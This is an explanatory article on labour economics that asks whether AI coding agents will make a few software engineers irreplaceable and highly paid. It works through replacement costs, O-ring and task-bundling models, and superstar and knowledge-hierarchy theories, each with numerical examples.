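# Does AI automation concentrate value in a few irreplaceable workers? What labour economics says about technology firms

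## What makes a worker hard to replace

Labour economists study how pay and employment change when machines take over part of people's work. Software firms have become a main test case for artificial intelligence (AI) because their staff use it heavily. Programmers use coding assistants, which suggest code while a person writes, and coding agents, which carry out a whole task, such as fixing a fault, and return the result for review. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on how firms control code that agents write, cites the figure as one sign of a wider shift.

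Some people in the industry expect this shift to make a software firm's value depend on a few irreplaceable people, who can therefore name their price. The developer Herrengt (2026), in *AI is removing the middle class of software engineering*, bets that money will flow to an "increasingly smaller number of people who can actually be trusted", while the rest become cheap to hire or lose their jobs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in January 2026 that "a single, very talented person" could now finish projects that used to need big teams. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) also reports Meta's own estimate that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, though this figure doesn't show what the extra output is worth or who gets the money. The economists Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, take seriously the prospect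 that AI could dilute the value of most people's expertise and amplify that of a few, but give equal weight to the possibility that it could open exclusive occupations to many more people.

The view combines three claims. The first is that as AI takes over routine work, the work left to people becomes more valuable. The second is that this extra value attaches to a few people rather than many. The third is that those few can turn their worth to the firm into wages, so that it does not all go to owners and customers. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. If AI makes checking code more valuable but a million programmers can do it, none of them has become irreplaceable. And an engineer whose departure would cost a firm millions may still earn an ordinary salary if no other firm has a use for what that engineer knows.

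### How a labour market sets pay

In the simplest model of a labour market, a firm compares the wage with a worker's marginal product, the extra output from adding one more worker. OpenStax's *The Theory of Labor Markets*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which all workers are equally able. One worker makes four units an hour. A second adds three, a third two and a fourth one, because they share the same equipment. If each unit sells for $4, the four workers add $16, $12, $8 and $4. At a going wage of $8, the firm hires only three people, since the fourth would cost $8 and bring in $4. All three earn $8, but only the third adds exactly that much. The surplus from the other two pays for equipment and goes into profit. Supply and demand across all the firms that hire such workers determine the $8 wage.

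In this model, pay depends on the value of one more worker, which can be far less than the value of the work as a whole. A bank would soon stop functioning if all its programmers walked out. But if one programmer leaves and two hundred equally good ones apply for the job, the bank loses very little, so it has no reason to pay more than the going wage to keep anyone.

The lecture slides *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compare two American occupations. Crossing guards earn a median of $36,370 a year and air traffic controllers $137,380. Both prevent fatal collisions, but most adults could learn to stop cars at a school crossing, while few can direct aircraft. On this account, expertise earns a high wage only if it serves a goal that people will pay for and few others have it.

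Technology can change how many people qualify for a job even when the job still needs doing. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did routine record-keeping 40 years ago. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, and wages rose 39% while employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the harder tasks, tracking and pricing. More people could do what was left, and wages fell 13% while employment grew 175%. Two occupations picked for their contrast are weak evidence on their own, but they show why knowing that AI will automate half of a job is not enough to tell whether the people in it will become scarcer.

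### Substitutes, complements and the cost of a departure

AI substitutes for a worker if cheaper AI lowers demand for that worker, and complements the worker if cheaper AI raises it. The same tool can do both within one team. Autor and Thompson observe that basic coding is a routine chore for a senior engineer but the main expertise of a junior one. An agent that does basic coding well may free the senior engineer for harder work and take away most of what the junior engineer had to offer.

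Whether a person is hard to replace is a separate matter, as an invented example helps to show. Suppose an engineer looks after a firm's payment system for $165,000 a year, and the best other job on offer pays $150,000. That other job is the engineer's outside option, which *Technology and incentives*, from the CORE Econ textbook, calls a reservation option. The $15,000 difference is a rent, meaning pay above what the person could get in the next best job, leaving aside how pleasant each job is.

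The firm has an outside option too. It can hire a newcomer at $150,000, plus a replacement cost of, say, $100,000, made up of $20,000 for recruitment, $30,000 for training, and $50,000 in output lost while the newcomer learns the system. If the newcomer would stay for four years, the replacement cost comes to $25,000 a year, so the firm gains by keeping the present engineer only if the salary is below $175,000. Bargaining theories concern where between $150,000 and $175,000 the salary will settle.

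Suppose the firm now buys coding agents, which help it launch in ten more countries, and it wants a second payments engineer to check the work. The agents complement this kind of engineer by making the work more valuable. But suppose they can also explain the payment code to a newcomer, which makes the present engineer easier to replace by cutting the replacement cost to $40,000, or $10,000 a year. The most the firm would pay to keep the present engineer then drops to $160,000, which is less than the engineer already earns.

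Replacing a worker would cost nothing in a market without friction, but real replacement costs are hard to measure. Surveys of what firms spend on hiring and training usually find a cost of about one month's pay. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used unexpected deaths of workers in small German firms to estimate a cost of 65% to 278% of a year's salary. The estimates differ partly because the higher ones include the cost of keeping the remaining staff and the loss of a person who suited the job unusually well. The higher estimates also depend on a model of how firms set wages.

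### Four meanings of "irreplaceable"

Arguments about AI and programmers often use "irreplaceable" to describe an essential task, a scarce skill, knowledge of a particular firm, or a particular person.

Renewing an online shop's security certificate is essential, because if it lapses, browsers warn customers away and sales stop. But any competent administrator can renew one, and a short program can do it automatically, so the task doesn't earn anyone a high wage. Economists who study automation are especially interested in bottleneck tasks, whose quality limits the value of everything else in a product. These tasks can also pay little if enough people do them well.

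A scarce skill raises pay. Few programmers can write the low-level code that gets the most out of a graphics chip, and many firms want it. But a firm that loses such a programmer can hire another at the market price, which is high for everyone with the skill, so the firm depends on the skill and not much on the person. This scarcity may also be short-lived. In *You have to beat the models at something*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) doubts that difficult specialities will protect colleagues for long. At the start of 2026, Goedecke listed making working changes to large codebases among the things AI models could not do, but had removed it by August.

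Firm-specific knowledge makes a worker more productive at one firm than elsewhere. The usual examples, such as knowing whom to ask for what, are small. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, the economist Lazear (2003) thought them too small to explain why people who leave a firm often lose so much pay. Lazear proposed instead that firms use common skills in uncommon mixtures. For example, a Silicon Valley start-up that sold tax software needed managers who knew tax law, economics and the programming language Java. Thousands of firms want one of these skills, but hardly any want all three in those proportions.

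With two skills, A and B, Lazear writes a worker's potential earnings at a firm as

y = λA + (1 − λ)B

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the firm gives to skill A. Take a manager with 80 units of tax knowledge and 20 of programming. At a firm with λ = 0.75 the manager is worth 60 + 5 = 65. At one with λ = 0.25 the same person is worth 20 + 15 = 35. Nothing in the manager's head has changed. In a thick market, meaning one with many suitable employers, a person who leaves has a better chance of finding a firm with nearly the same weights and loses less by moving, so how firm-specific a skill is depends partly on who else is hiring nearby. The employer faces the mirror image of this. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger gives the example of a biomedical firm, which can replace an engineer more easily if other biomedical firms cluster around it.

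Lazear predicts that workers with firm-specific knowledge earn more than they could elsewhere but less than they are worth to the firm, because the worker and the firm share the gain from that knowledge. The sudden loss of such a worker should therefore hurt the firm, whereas the firm would benefit if long-serving staff were simply overpaid.

In software, much of this knowledge concerns the code itself. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with an unwritten rule that any code setting up a connection to a language model also had to register the connection in a shared directory, where other parts of the program would look for it. A coding agent wrote code that ran without error but missed this rule and one other, and failed every test. Across a set of such specialised tasks, the agent succeeded on its first attempt 19.1% of the time, and only about 23% of the time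 when given all the existing code its solution depended on. These percentages are out of date because the agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model well behind today's best. However, Goedecke, who works with recent models, finds that they now seldom make logical errors but still make errors of this type, such as rebuilding a module the firm already has or making a change in the wrong system.

A worker is hard to replace when their departure would cost the firm much more than a substitute's wage. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on the person, the firm and the market together. If five engineers all know the unwritten rules, any one of them can leave without much harm, but the only engineer who understands the payment system is hard to replace.

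Software engineers measure this kind of dependence by the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimated it from records of who had written what. The program removes the developer with the most files, then the next, until the remaining authors cover less than half of the files. Of 133 popular open-source projects, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. The dependence can fade. In 1994 businesses hesitated to use the programming language Python because they feared it would not survive without its creator, Guido van Rossum, but a large community later grew around it.

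In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) applied the same measure to 36,464 open-source projects and found that about 90% had at some point lost all their core developers, usually a single person. Only 27% of those projects attracted a new one. Some of the developers probably left because their project was already finished or failing, so the low recovery rate can't all be attributed to their departure. Open-source projects also rely heavily on volunteers, whereas a firm can pay someone to take over.

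### Why software is a telling case

If AI concentrates value in a few people, the effect should appear early in software firms. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call software engineering the profession in which AI's abilities are most advanced, and few regulations slow its use. They argue that AI reduces the work of writing code but leaves people to decide what to build and to deliver it. Copies of software also cost almost nothing to make, so one person's improvement can reach millions of users at once. That is a condition for the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability become large differences in pay.

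Undocumented knowledge does the most to make a worker hard to replace, and firms have begun to collect it. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system built at the German software company SAP that gathers lessons from coding work, with the contributor's consent, and passes them to other people's agents. By 22 July 2026 a few teams had contributed 900 lessons, which the system had turned into 1,144 stored notes. Nobody has yet measured whether the notes improve the agents' work. Jiang and colleagues had an agent practise by rewriting parts of a project and record where its version behaved differently from the original. With those records, it solved 16.7% more tasks than the best rival method. Each undocumented rule that such a system records lowers the cost of replacing the engineer who knew it.

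Agents can also raise that cost by producing code that no person has understood. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) points out that a truck factor calculated on such code no longer measures who knows how the files work, only who submitted them. Herrengt describes asking a colleague where the data in a week-old feature came from, and watching the colleague ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A firm with code like that may depend heavily on the one engineer who can still follow it, or may have no such engineer.

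## When automating some tasks raises the value of the rest

The first of the three claims is that the work left to people becomes more valuable as machines take over the rest. This makes sense when tasks depend on one another, so that one task done badly spoils the others. If the tasks were unrelated, automating a third of them would not change the value of the other two thirds. Economists often model this dependence by multiplying the quality of the tasks instead of adding it up.

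### Kremer's O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described products that a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because a seal called an O-ring failed. In its simplest form, the production function (the formula that turns work into output) is

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where Y is output and each q is the quality of one task, such as the chance of doing it without a serious mistake. If ten people each get their task right 99% of the time, the product works 90% of the time. If they each get it right 95% of the time, it works only 60% of the time.

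Multiplication also affects who works with whom. Suppose two programmers each get their half of a project right 90% of the time, and two others 60% of the time. If the strong programmers work together, the two teams together finish an average of 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 working projects. Mixed teams finish 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. A firm that already has one strong programmer therefore gains more from a second than a firm with a weaker programmer would, and can outbid it. Kremer showed that strong workers end up together and that pay rises steeply with skill.

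The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* states the theory's crucial assumption that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. This is plausible for designing a database but less so for finding bugs, where three average testers may well find more than one excellent tester.

### How automation lets a worker focus

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied the same multiplication to the tasks inside one person's job. A newsletter essay by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains their model. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. The quality of each task equals the worker's productivity, a, times the hours spent on it. The firm can instead pay r to rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ (theta) and takes none of the worker's time.

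Because the tasks are all alike, the worker does best to split the hours equally, and output is (ah/n)ⁿ. Once machines do k of the tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k that remain, and output is

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a programmer has three tasks: deciding what a feature should do, writing the code, and checking it. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. If the programmer spends one hour on each task, output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a coding agent then writes the code at the same quality, the programmer can spend an hour and a half on each of the other two tasks, and output rises to 1.5 × 1 × 1.5 = 2.25. All of the gain comes from the extra time for deciding and checking. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

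An agent that writes worse code than the programmer can still be worth using. Output with the agent is 2.25 × θ, which exceeds the original output of 1 when θ is above about 0.44. This calculation leaves out the agent's cost.

The programmer's working day becomes worth more only if the qualities of the tasks are multiplied. If they were added, the programmer's three hours would contribute 3 both before and after automation, and the agent would contribute another 1. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up how much of a job's work AI can do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. On such an index, the programmer's job would count as one-third exposed, even though the programmer's output has more than doubled.

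The size of the gain depends on some generous assumptions. In the example, 50% more time for checking makes the checking 50% better. If quality rose only with the square root of hours, output would reach 1.5 instead of 2.25, and the agent's code would need a quality of at least 0.67. Software also tolerates faults better than a space shuttle does. Multiplication suits tasks like building a payment system, where a fault can make the whole product worthless, much better than tasks like drawing an icon, where it can't.

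The model also implies that firms may automate in jumps. Suppose agents could do any of the three tasks at quality 2, and automating each task cost the equivalent of 5 units of output. With no automation, the firm gets 1. If it automates only coding, the programmer spends 1.5 hours on each of the other two tasks and output rises to 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is less than the agent costs. If it automates coding and checking, the programmer spends all three hours deciding what to build. Output is then 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and the firm keeps 2 after paying 10. A firm that tried agents on coding alone would therefore wrongly conclude that they weren't worth the cost. At these costs, a firm would automate nothing while agents slowly improved, then automate two tasks at once when agent quality reached about 1.9.

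Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also predict jumps, but theirs come from the order of the steps in a workflow. An agent that writes code, runs the tests and repairs the failures may need only one human check at the end. If a person had to run the tests, the work would pass from the agent to that person and back. They find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. This fits their model, but it could also be because neighbouring steps are similar.

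### What ends the rise

Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation because better machines raise the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. To see where this effect stops, suppose the agents in the example cost nothing and could do all three tasks if the firm let them. The programmer's contribution is then the most the firm can produce with the programmer minus what it can produce with agents alone.

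| Quality of agents | Best output with the programmer | Output from agents alone | Programmer's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

The programmer's contribution quadruples as the agents improve from nothing to quality 2, then falls to zero by the time they reach quality 3. From quality 1 upwards, the programmer does the same single task for the same three hours, while the firm's ability to manage without anyone changes. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* makes the general point that once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may still be growing while the firm's outside option also improves, which makes the effect on wages hard to predict. If agents could never do the third task, the contribution would keep growing. The first claim therefore depends on a lasting bottleneck,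 and in software the list of things that only people can do has been getting shorter, as Goedecke's 2026 revisions to one such list show.

Firms also have more reason to automate a worker's last task than the ones before it. In an essay, aleximas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. Automating it saves the firm the worker's whole salary if it is the only task left, but the firm must keep paying that salary if the worker still has 19 others. aleximas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight tasks that depend on one another. One reader was more pessimistic about office workers, predicting that they will become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

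More output per person does not guarantee more jobs or higher pay either. A firm that needed 100 programmers before the agents arrived could now produce the same amount with 45. It would keep all 100 only if customers bought 2.25 times as much. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. Cheaper software leads to more programming jobs if the elasticity is above 1, and fewer if it is below 1. If every firm has the same agents, competition may also divide the price of a feature by 2.25. Each programmer would then produce 2.25 times as many features but bring in no more money, and the gain would go to customers.

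### Who can do the work that is left

In the O-ring models, a bottleneck task gains value no matter how many people can do it. In his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) asks whether it is correct to equate bottlenecks with rising scarcity. It may not be if automation also increases the number of people who can do the remaining work.

Autor and Thompson's expertise model ranks tasks from easiest to hardest. It assumes that workers can do every task up to their level of expertise and none above it. It also assumes bundling, meaning that everyone in an occupation must do all of its tasks that haven't been automated. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

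Suppose 100 people have expertise levels from 1 to 100, and a job combines tasks at levels 20, 50 and 80. Only the 21 people at level 80 or above can do it. If software takes over the hardest task, the job requires only level 50, so 51 people qualify. More people enter the job, employment grows and the wage falls. If software takes over the easiest task instead, the job still requires level 80. The people who qualify spend more of the day on work that few others can do, so they produce more and earn more.

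Autor and Thompson also predict that removing easy tasks shrinks the pool of people who qualify. The ranking alone can't produce this, because everyone in the job could already do its hardest task. The job must also become more demanding, for example because workers use the time freed by automation to do harder work. Their data include the tasks that occupations gained as well as those they lost.

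Accounting clerks lost their easier tasks and became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks lost their harder tasks and became more numerous and worse paid. The same pattern appears across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson scored each task by how much its description used rare words specific to a field, then compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. By contrast, occupations that gained tasks added both jobs and pay.

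Because occupations may change for many reasons, Autor and Thompson also tried to predict the changes from the routine tasks each occupation involved in 1977, before computers took over most of them. Wages later fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the expert ones and rose where they had been the easy ones. This is fairly strong evidence about the direction of pay, but the evidence about employment is weaker. Autor and Thompson accept that jobs such as bookkeeping may have shrunk simply because each clerk could do more and firms needed only so much bookkeeping.

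If the model is right, the effect of automation on software engineers depends heavily on which tasks are automated first. Agents that write routine code favour senior engineers over junior ones, but if agents later learn to design systems, they will take over the senior engineer's most expert task, and that job will require less expertise too. Automation can also remove the expert tasks first. Amazon's stock systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work, and Autor and Thompson note that robots may now remove the physical part and leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

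However, the model offers little support for the idea that a few people are irreplaceable, because any two workers who qualify for an occupation produce the same amount in it. Automation can make senior engineers scarce as a group, but it gives no reason for one to earn ten times as much as another.

### Why some jobs split and others hold together

Models with fixed bundles of tasks leave out a firm's ability to reorganise jobs. When agents take over part of a job, a firm can keep the remaining tasks together, divide them among specialists, or add them to somebody else's job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) studies how firms make this choice. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so giving easy tasks to an expert wastes expensive time. But handing them to somebody else takes extra time, because that person must first work out what the expert has already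 done and why.

Suppose a senior engineer costs $100 an hour and a junior $50, and a coding task takes either of them four hours. The junior also needs three hours to understand the design behind it. The senior would cost $400 and the junior $350, so the firm gives the task to the junior.

Now suppose an agent can write the code for $20, but someone who understands the design must spend an hour instructing it and checking the result. The senior can do the task for $120, while the junior, who still needs three hours to catch up, would cost $220. The task moves into the senior's job, and the junior loses it even though the agent still needs human supervision. Gans finds this pattern where operating the machine requires the job holder's knowledge of the context. He also finds that protecting the bundle of a top job can eliminate the less expert role that used to include the automated task.

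Suppose instead that the agent comes with a standardised interface, such as a form for describing the task and automatic tests for accepting the code. Somebody with no knowledge of the design could then supervise it for $70, and the senior would do better to hand the task over. In Gans's model, machines with such an interface split jobs up.

AI can change who does a task without automating the task itself. A second task might also take four hours, but a junior would first need five hours to understand it. The senior does it, because that costs $400 and the junior would cost $450. If an AI model explains the design well enough to cut those five hours to two, the junior's cost falls to $300 and the junior does the task instead. Agents could therefore harm junior engineers if they mainly replace coding, or help them if they mainly replace the long explanations that coding requires.

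Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets set prices for jobs, not tasks, so one can't tell much about an occupation from what AI can do without also knowing how costly it is to separate the job's tasks. In a weak bundle, different people, or a person and a machine, can easily share the tasks. In a strong bundle, as Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* explains, the person who does one part has to do the others or the job can't be done.

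The notes of a talk published by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance give three reasons why a bundle of tasks may be strong: the tasks need close timing, doing one teaches the worker something needed for another, or nobody can judge their results separately. Their example is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists. Radiologists are now among the best-paid medical specialists, with record hiring, because they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

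Much junior coding looks like a weak bundle. A team lead describes a fault, the junior repairs it, and tests show fairly quickly whether the repair works. An agent can take over the repair without changing the other steps. The tasks in senior design work are harder to separate. An engineer who has spent months reading a payment system's code will design better changes to it. When a new design fails, firms may be unable to tell whether the plan or the code was at fault, so they have reason to make one person responsible for both. If the system goes down at night, the person on call may have to diagnose the fault, choose a fix and make it within minutes.

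Still, these labels describe people's work, not their rank. A junior who talks to customers all day may have a strong bundle, while a senior who writes detailed specifications for other teams may have a weak one. If the theory is right, firms that adopt agents should cut back most on junior coding jobs, which researchers can test with hiring records. The effect on pay is harder to measure. An earlier version of Gans's paper warned that studies assuming the old bundle of tasks still exists can even mistake a wage gain for a loss, since a skill that once had no effect on the wage may come to determine most of it.

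### Two estimates of who gains

Two teams have estimated who would gain from AI across the whole American labour market. Both used a survey that has followed Americans' careers since 1979 and official lists of what each occupation involves, but they reached different conclusions about why some workers gain more than others.

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, focus on differences between people in the same occupation. They grouped about 19,000 tasks into 38 types and estimated how good workers are at each type from their wages and the jobs they chose. For instance, if economists need to code and write while software engineers mainly code, the wage someone earned as an engineer shows how well they code, and the wage they earned as an economist then shows how well they write. When AI takes over a task, workers spend more of their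 time on the others, and they gain or lose depending on how good they are at those.

Lazear's formula for skill mixtures shows how this works. If a programming job gives equal weight to coding and to finding out what customers need, a programmer with 80 units of coding skill and 40 of customer skill is worth 60, and so is one with the reverse. If agents take over all the coding, the weight on customer skill rises to one, so the first programmer is worth 40 and the second 80. A support worker with 10 units of coding skill and 70 of customer skill, who would have been worth 40 as a programmer, is now worth 70. Anything the agents add to output would raise all three figures.

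Freund and Mann find each of these people in their projections. In office jobs with high exposure to AI, people especially good at processing information leave for other work and take large pay cuts. People who are better at coordination and dealing with customers stay and earn more. The largest gains go to outsiders who can now move in. The average wage in a highly exposed occupation can therefore rise even though many of its original workers lose, so we can't infer what happens to a given worker from the occupation's exposure or average pay. This version of the model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it leaves out customers' gains and any fall in pay as output becomes cheaper.

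Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add something that AI may do to the tasks people keep. They distinguish automation, in which AI does the task, from augmentation, in which it makes everyone faster at the task, and from simplification, in which it lowers the skill the task requires. Simplification helps only people who previously fell short. In their model, a worker who falls short by a gap g in one skill, on a scale from 1 to 7, has their productivity at the task multiplied by

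exp(−0.044 × g²)

A gap of one point lowers productivity by about 4%, and a gap of three points by 33%. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the three-point gap shrinks to two points, which lowers productivity by 16%. The person with that gap becomes about 25% more productive, while someone who already met the requirement gains nothing.

In Althoff and Reichardt's middle scenario, AI raises average wages by 28% and reduces the 90–10 ratio by 24%. This ratio is the wage that only a tenth of workers exceed divided by the wage that only a tenth fall below. It falls by 13% if AI progresses slowly and by 33% if AI progresses rapidly. Workers near the very top gain almost nothing. These results cover wages across the whole economy, so they don't rule out a few enormous salaries at software firms.

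The average wage gain depends on how readily less skilled workers take up AI. They have been slower to do so, and when Althoff and Reichardt include the costs that seem to hold them back, average wages rise by only 0.3%, though the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%.

Inequality falls in Althoff and Reichardt's model because they assume that AI simplifies tasks. When they remove this assumption and leave only automation and augmentation, inequality rises slightly. Freund and Mann's model has no separate simplification effect. AI changes which tasks fill the day but doesn't make the remaining ones easier, so people who were bad at those tasks have no protection. The two teams' results are now closer, since low earners also gain more than high earners in the 2026 version of Freund and Mann's paper. In that version, moderate exposure to AI helps workers on average and high exposure harms them. But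 Freund and Mann attribute low earners' larger gains to the shift between tasks, which Althoff and Reichardt find has little effect on inequality.

How much AI simplifies tasks is also the hardest input to measure. Althoff and Reichardt asked language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to rate the skill each task requires with and without AI. Job advertisements provide some independent support for the ratings. After 2022, employers began to ask for less expertise in the occupations where the ratings predicted the most simplification, a trend that had not existed before. But employers may have changed their advertisements for other reasons, and lower stated requirements do not prove that the work has become easier.

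Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, show that automation's effect on inequality depends on whether the people who are good at the automated task are also good at the others. Suppose a worker's output is the square root of coding skill times design skill. An engineer with 4 in coding and 9 in design produces 6, and one with 1 and 4 produces 2. If both can use an agent with a coding skill of 4, the first still produces 6 and the second now produces 4, so the gap halves from 4 to 2. If the agent improves to 9, they produce 9 and 6, and the gap widens again to 3. Automation can also create a gap between workers whose output was equal but whose skills differed. An engineer with 1 in coding and 9 in design produces 3, as does one with 9 and 1. An agent with a coding skill of 9 raises the first engineer's output to 9 and leaves the second's at 3.

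A junior engineer who codes well but designs badly loses if agents take over the coding and leave design as hard as it was. If agents also lower the skill that design requires, by comparing options or pointing out likely failures, the junior may be able to do work that used to belong to seniors. But people in Althoff and Reichardt's model learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability, so they learn less when tasks become simpler. Average skill falls, most of all in verbal and technical work, and this effect alone lowers average wages by 3%. Engineers who learned to design systems without such help could therefore become scarcer, although their scarcity would be worth little once agents made the same skill unnecessary.

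## When the gains go to a few people

Automation may make senior engineers scarce as a group, but the gains will go to a few of them only if some become worth far more than others. This could happen if the best engineers' work reaches many more customers, or if they can direct many more workers. AI may help with both, though it may also learn to do what made those engineers special.

### Superstars

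In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen attributed the superstar effect to two conditions. Products are imperfect substitutes, meaning that several mediocre ones don't add up to one excellent one, so customers will pay extra for the best. Reproduction is also cheap, which lets the best producer serve a large market.

Suppose two programmers each write a program for filling in tax returns. One program saves each user $110 a year and the other saves $100. A million people need such a program, nobody gains from having both, and copies cost nothing to make. The programmer with the weaker program will cut its price almost to zero to avoid losing every customer. The other programmer can then charge just under $10 and still offer a better deal, so she takes the whole market and earns about $10 million, while her competitor earns nothing.

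If the same two people filled in tax returns by hand, their pay would be much closer. Suppose each has time for 1,000 clients, and far more people than that want help. One can charge up to $110 per client and the other up to $100, so they earn $110,000 and $100,000.

A superstar's income depends on the gap between the best product and the next best. If the better of two programs saves a million users $110 each and the weaker one would save them $100 each, the better programmer earns $10 million and users keep the other $100 million in savings. If a coding agent helped the weaker programmer raise the saving to $109 per user, the better programmer's income would fall to $1 million, even though the better program was still just as good.

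Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that Rosen's model does not strictly need imperfect substitution. Total earnings can rise faster than talent simply because talented people produce more. Suppose customers pay $1 for each unit of a program's quality, whoever wrote it. Serving m thousand customers costs m²/2 thousand dollars, because each new customer is harder to reach than the last. The writer of a quality-10 program earns most by serving 10,000 customers, which leaves $50,000 after costs. With quality 11, the best number is 11,000 customers, which leaves $60,500, so a program that is 10% better earns 21% more.

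More generally, if costs rise with the number of customers to the power b, income rises with quality to the power b/(b − 1). When b is 1.1, each extra customer costs only slightly more to serve than the last, and a program that is 10% better earns nearly three times as much. Imperfect substitution matters in Perri's own model, which explains why pay per unit of work, as well as total earnings, would rise ever faster with talent.

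Teams write most commercial software, so it is often unclear whose talent made the best product better than the next best. And when the programmer is an employee, the firm receives the $10 million first.

### Experts who answer other people's questions

An expert can influence a large amount of work without doing it personally. In the model of knowledge hierarchies that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers try each task themselves and take the problems they can't solve to an expert. Let z be the share of problems that workers solve alone, and h the time the expert spends on each question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a task. A team of n workers raises n(1 − z) questions, which take up hn(1 − z) of the expert's time. The expert is fully busy when this equals 1, so the span, meaning the number of workers one expert can support, is

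n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

Suppose each programmer does one task a day and each question takes the expert half a day, so h = 0.5. If programmers solve 80% of problems alone, each one uses a tenth of the expert's day, and the expert can support 10 of them. If they solve 90% alone, half as many problems need the expert's help, so the span doubles to 20.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, show that such hierarchies make both knowledge and wages more unequal than if everyone worked alone. The least skilled learn less, and they earn less relative to others. The paper also finds that easier learning and easier communication have opposite effects on wage inequality. AI could make both easier. Using AI to teach a junior engineer how a database works makes learning easier, while using it to condense the junior's problem into three lines for a senior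 makes communication easier. We therefore can't infer how AI affects inequality just from knowing that a firm uses it to share knowledge.

### Agents that work and assistants that advise

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this hierarchy. In the model, all copies of the AI have the same knowledge, and there is enough computing power to run more copies than people can work with. Autonomous AI can take on tasks as a worker does and answer questions, while advice-only AI can only answer questions. Most products fall in between, but a coding agent is closer to autonomous AI and a coding assistant is closer to advice-only AI.

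Their charts set h at 0.5 and assume that knowledge is spread evenly, from people who can solve no problems alone to people who can solve all of them. Under these assumptions, their equations give the pay below, where 1 is the output of someone who works alone and solves every problem.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
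| Autonomous AI that solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advice-only AI that solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice-only AI that solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The weaker autonomous AI harms the least knowledgeable people because it competes with them for routine work. The best experts also move from human teams to supervising AI agents, so the remaining workers get help from less knowledgeable people. Ide and Talamàs see a parallel in investment banking, where Beane and Anthony (2024) found that junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks they used to share. This parallel is only anecdotal evidence for the model.

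The stronger autonomous AI raises pay for the least skilled workers because it can also answer their questions more cheaply than a human expert can. Workers in the middle of the skill range earn less. Pay for someone who can solve 85% of problems, the same share as the AI, falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

Advice-only AI helps the least knowledgeable people most because it gives them answers without competing for their tasks. It also costs almost nothing to use, since computing power that can't do tasks on its own has no better use. The most knowledgeable people are worse off than with autonomous AI, because advice-only AI competes with them to give advice and doesn't provide new agents for them to direct. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a rule limiting AI to advice would reduce output as well as inequality.

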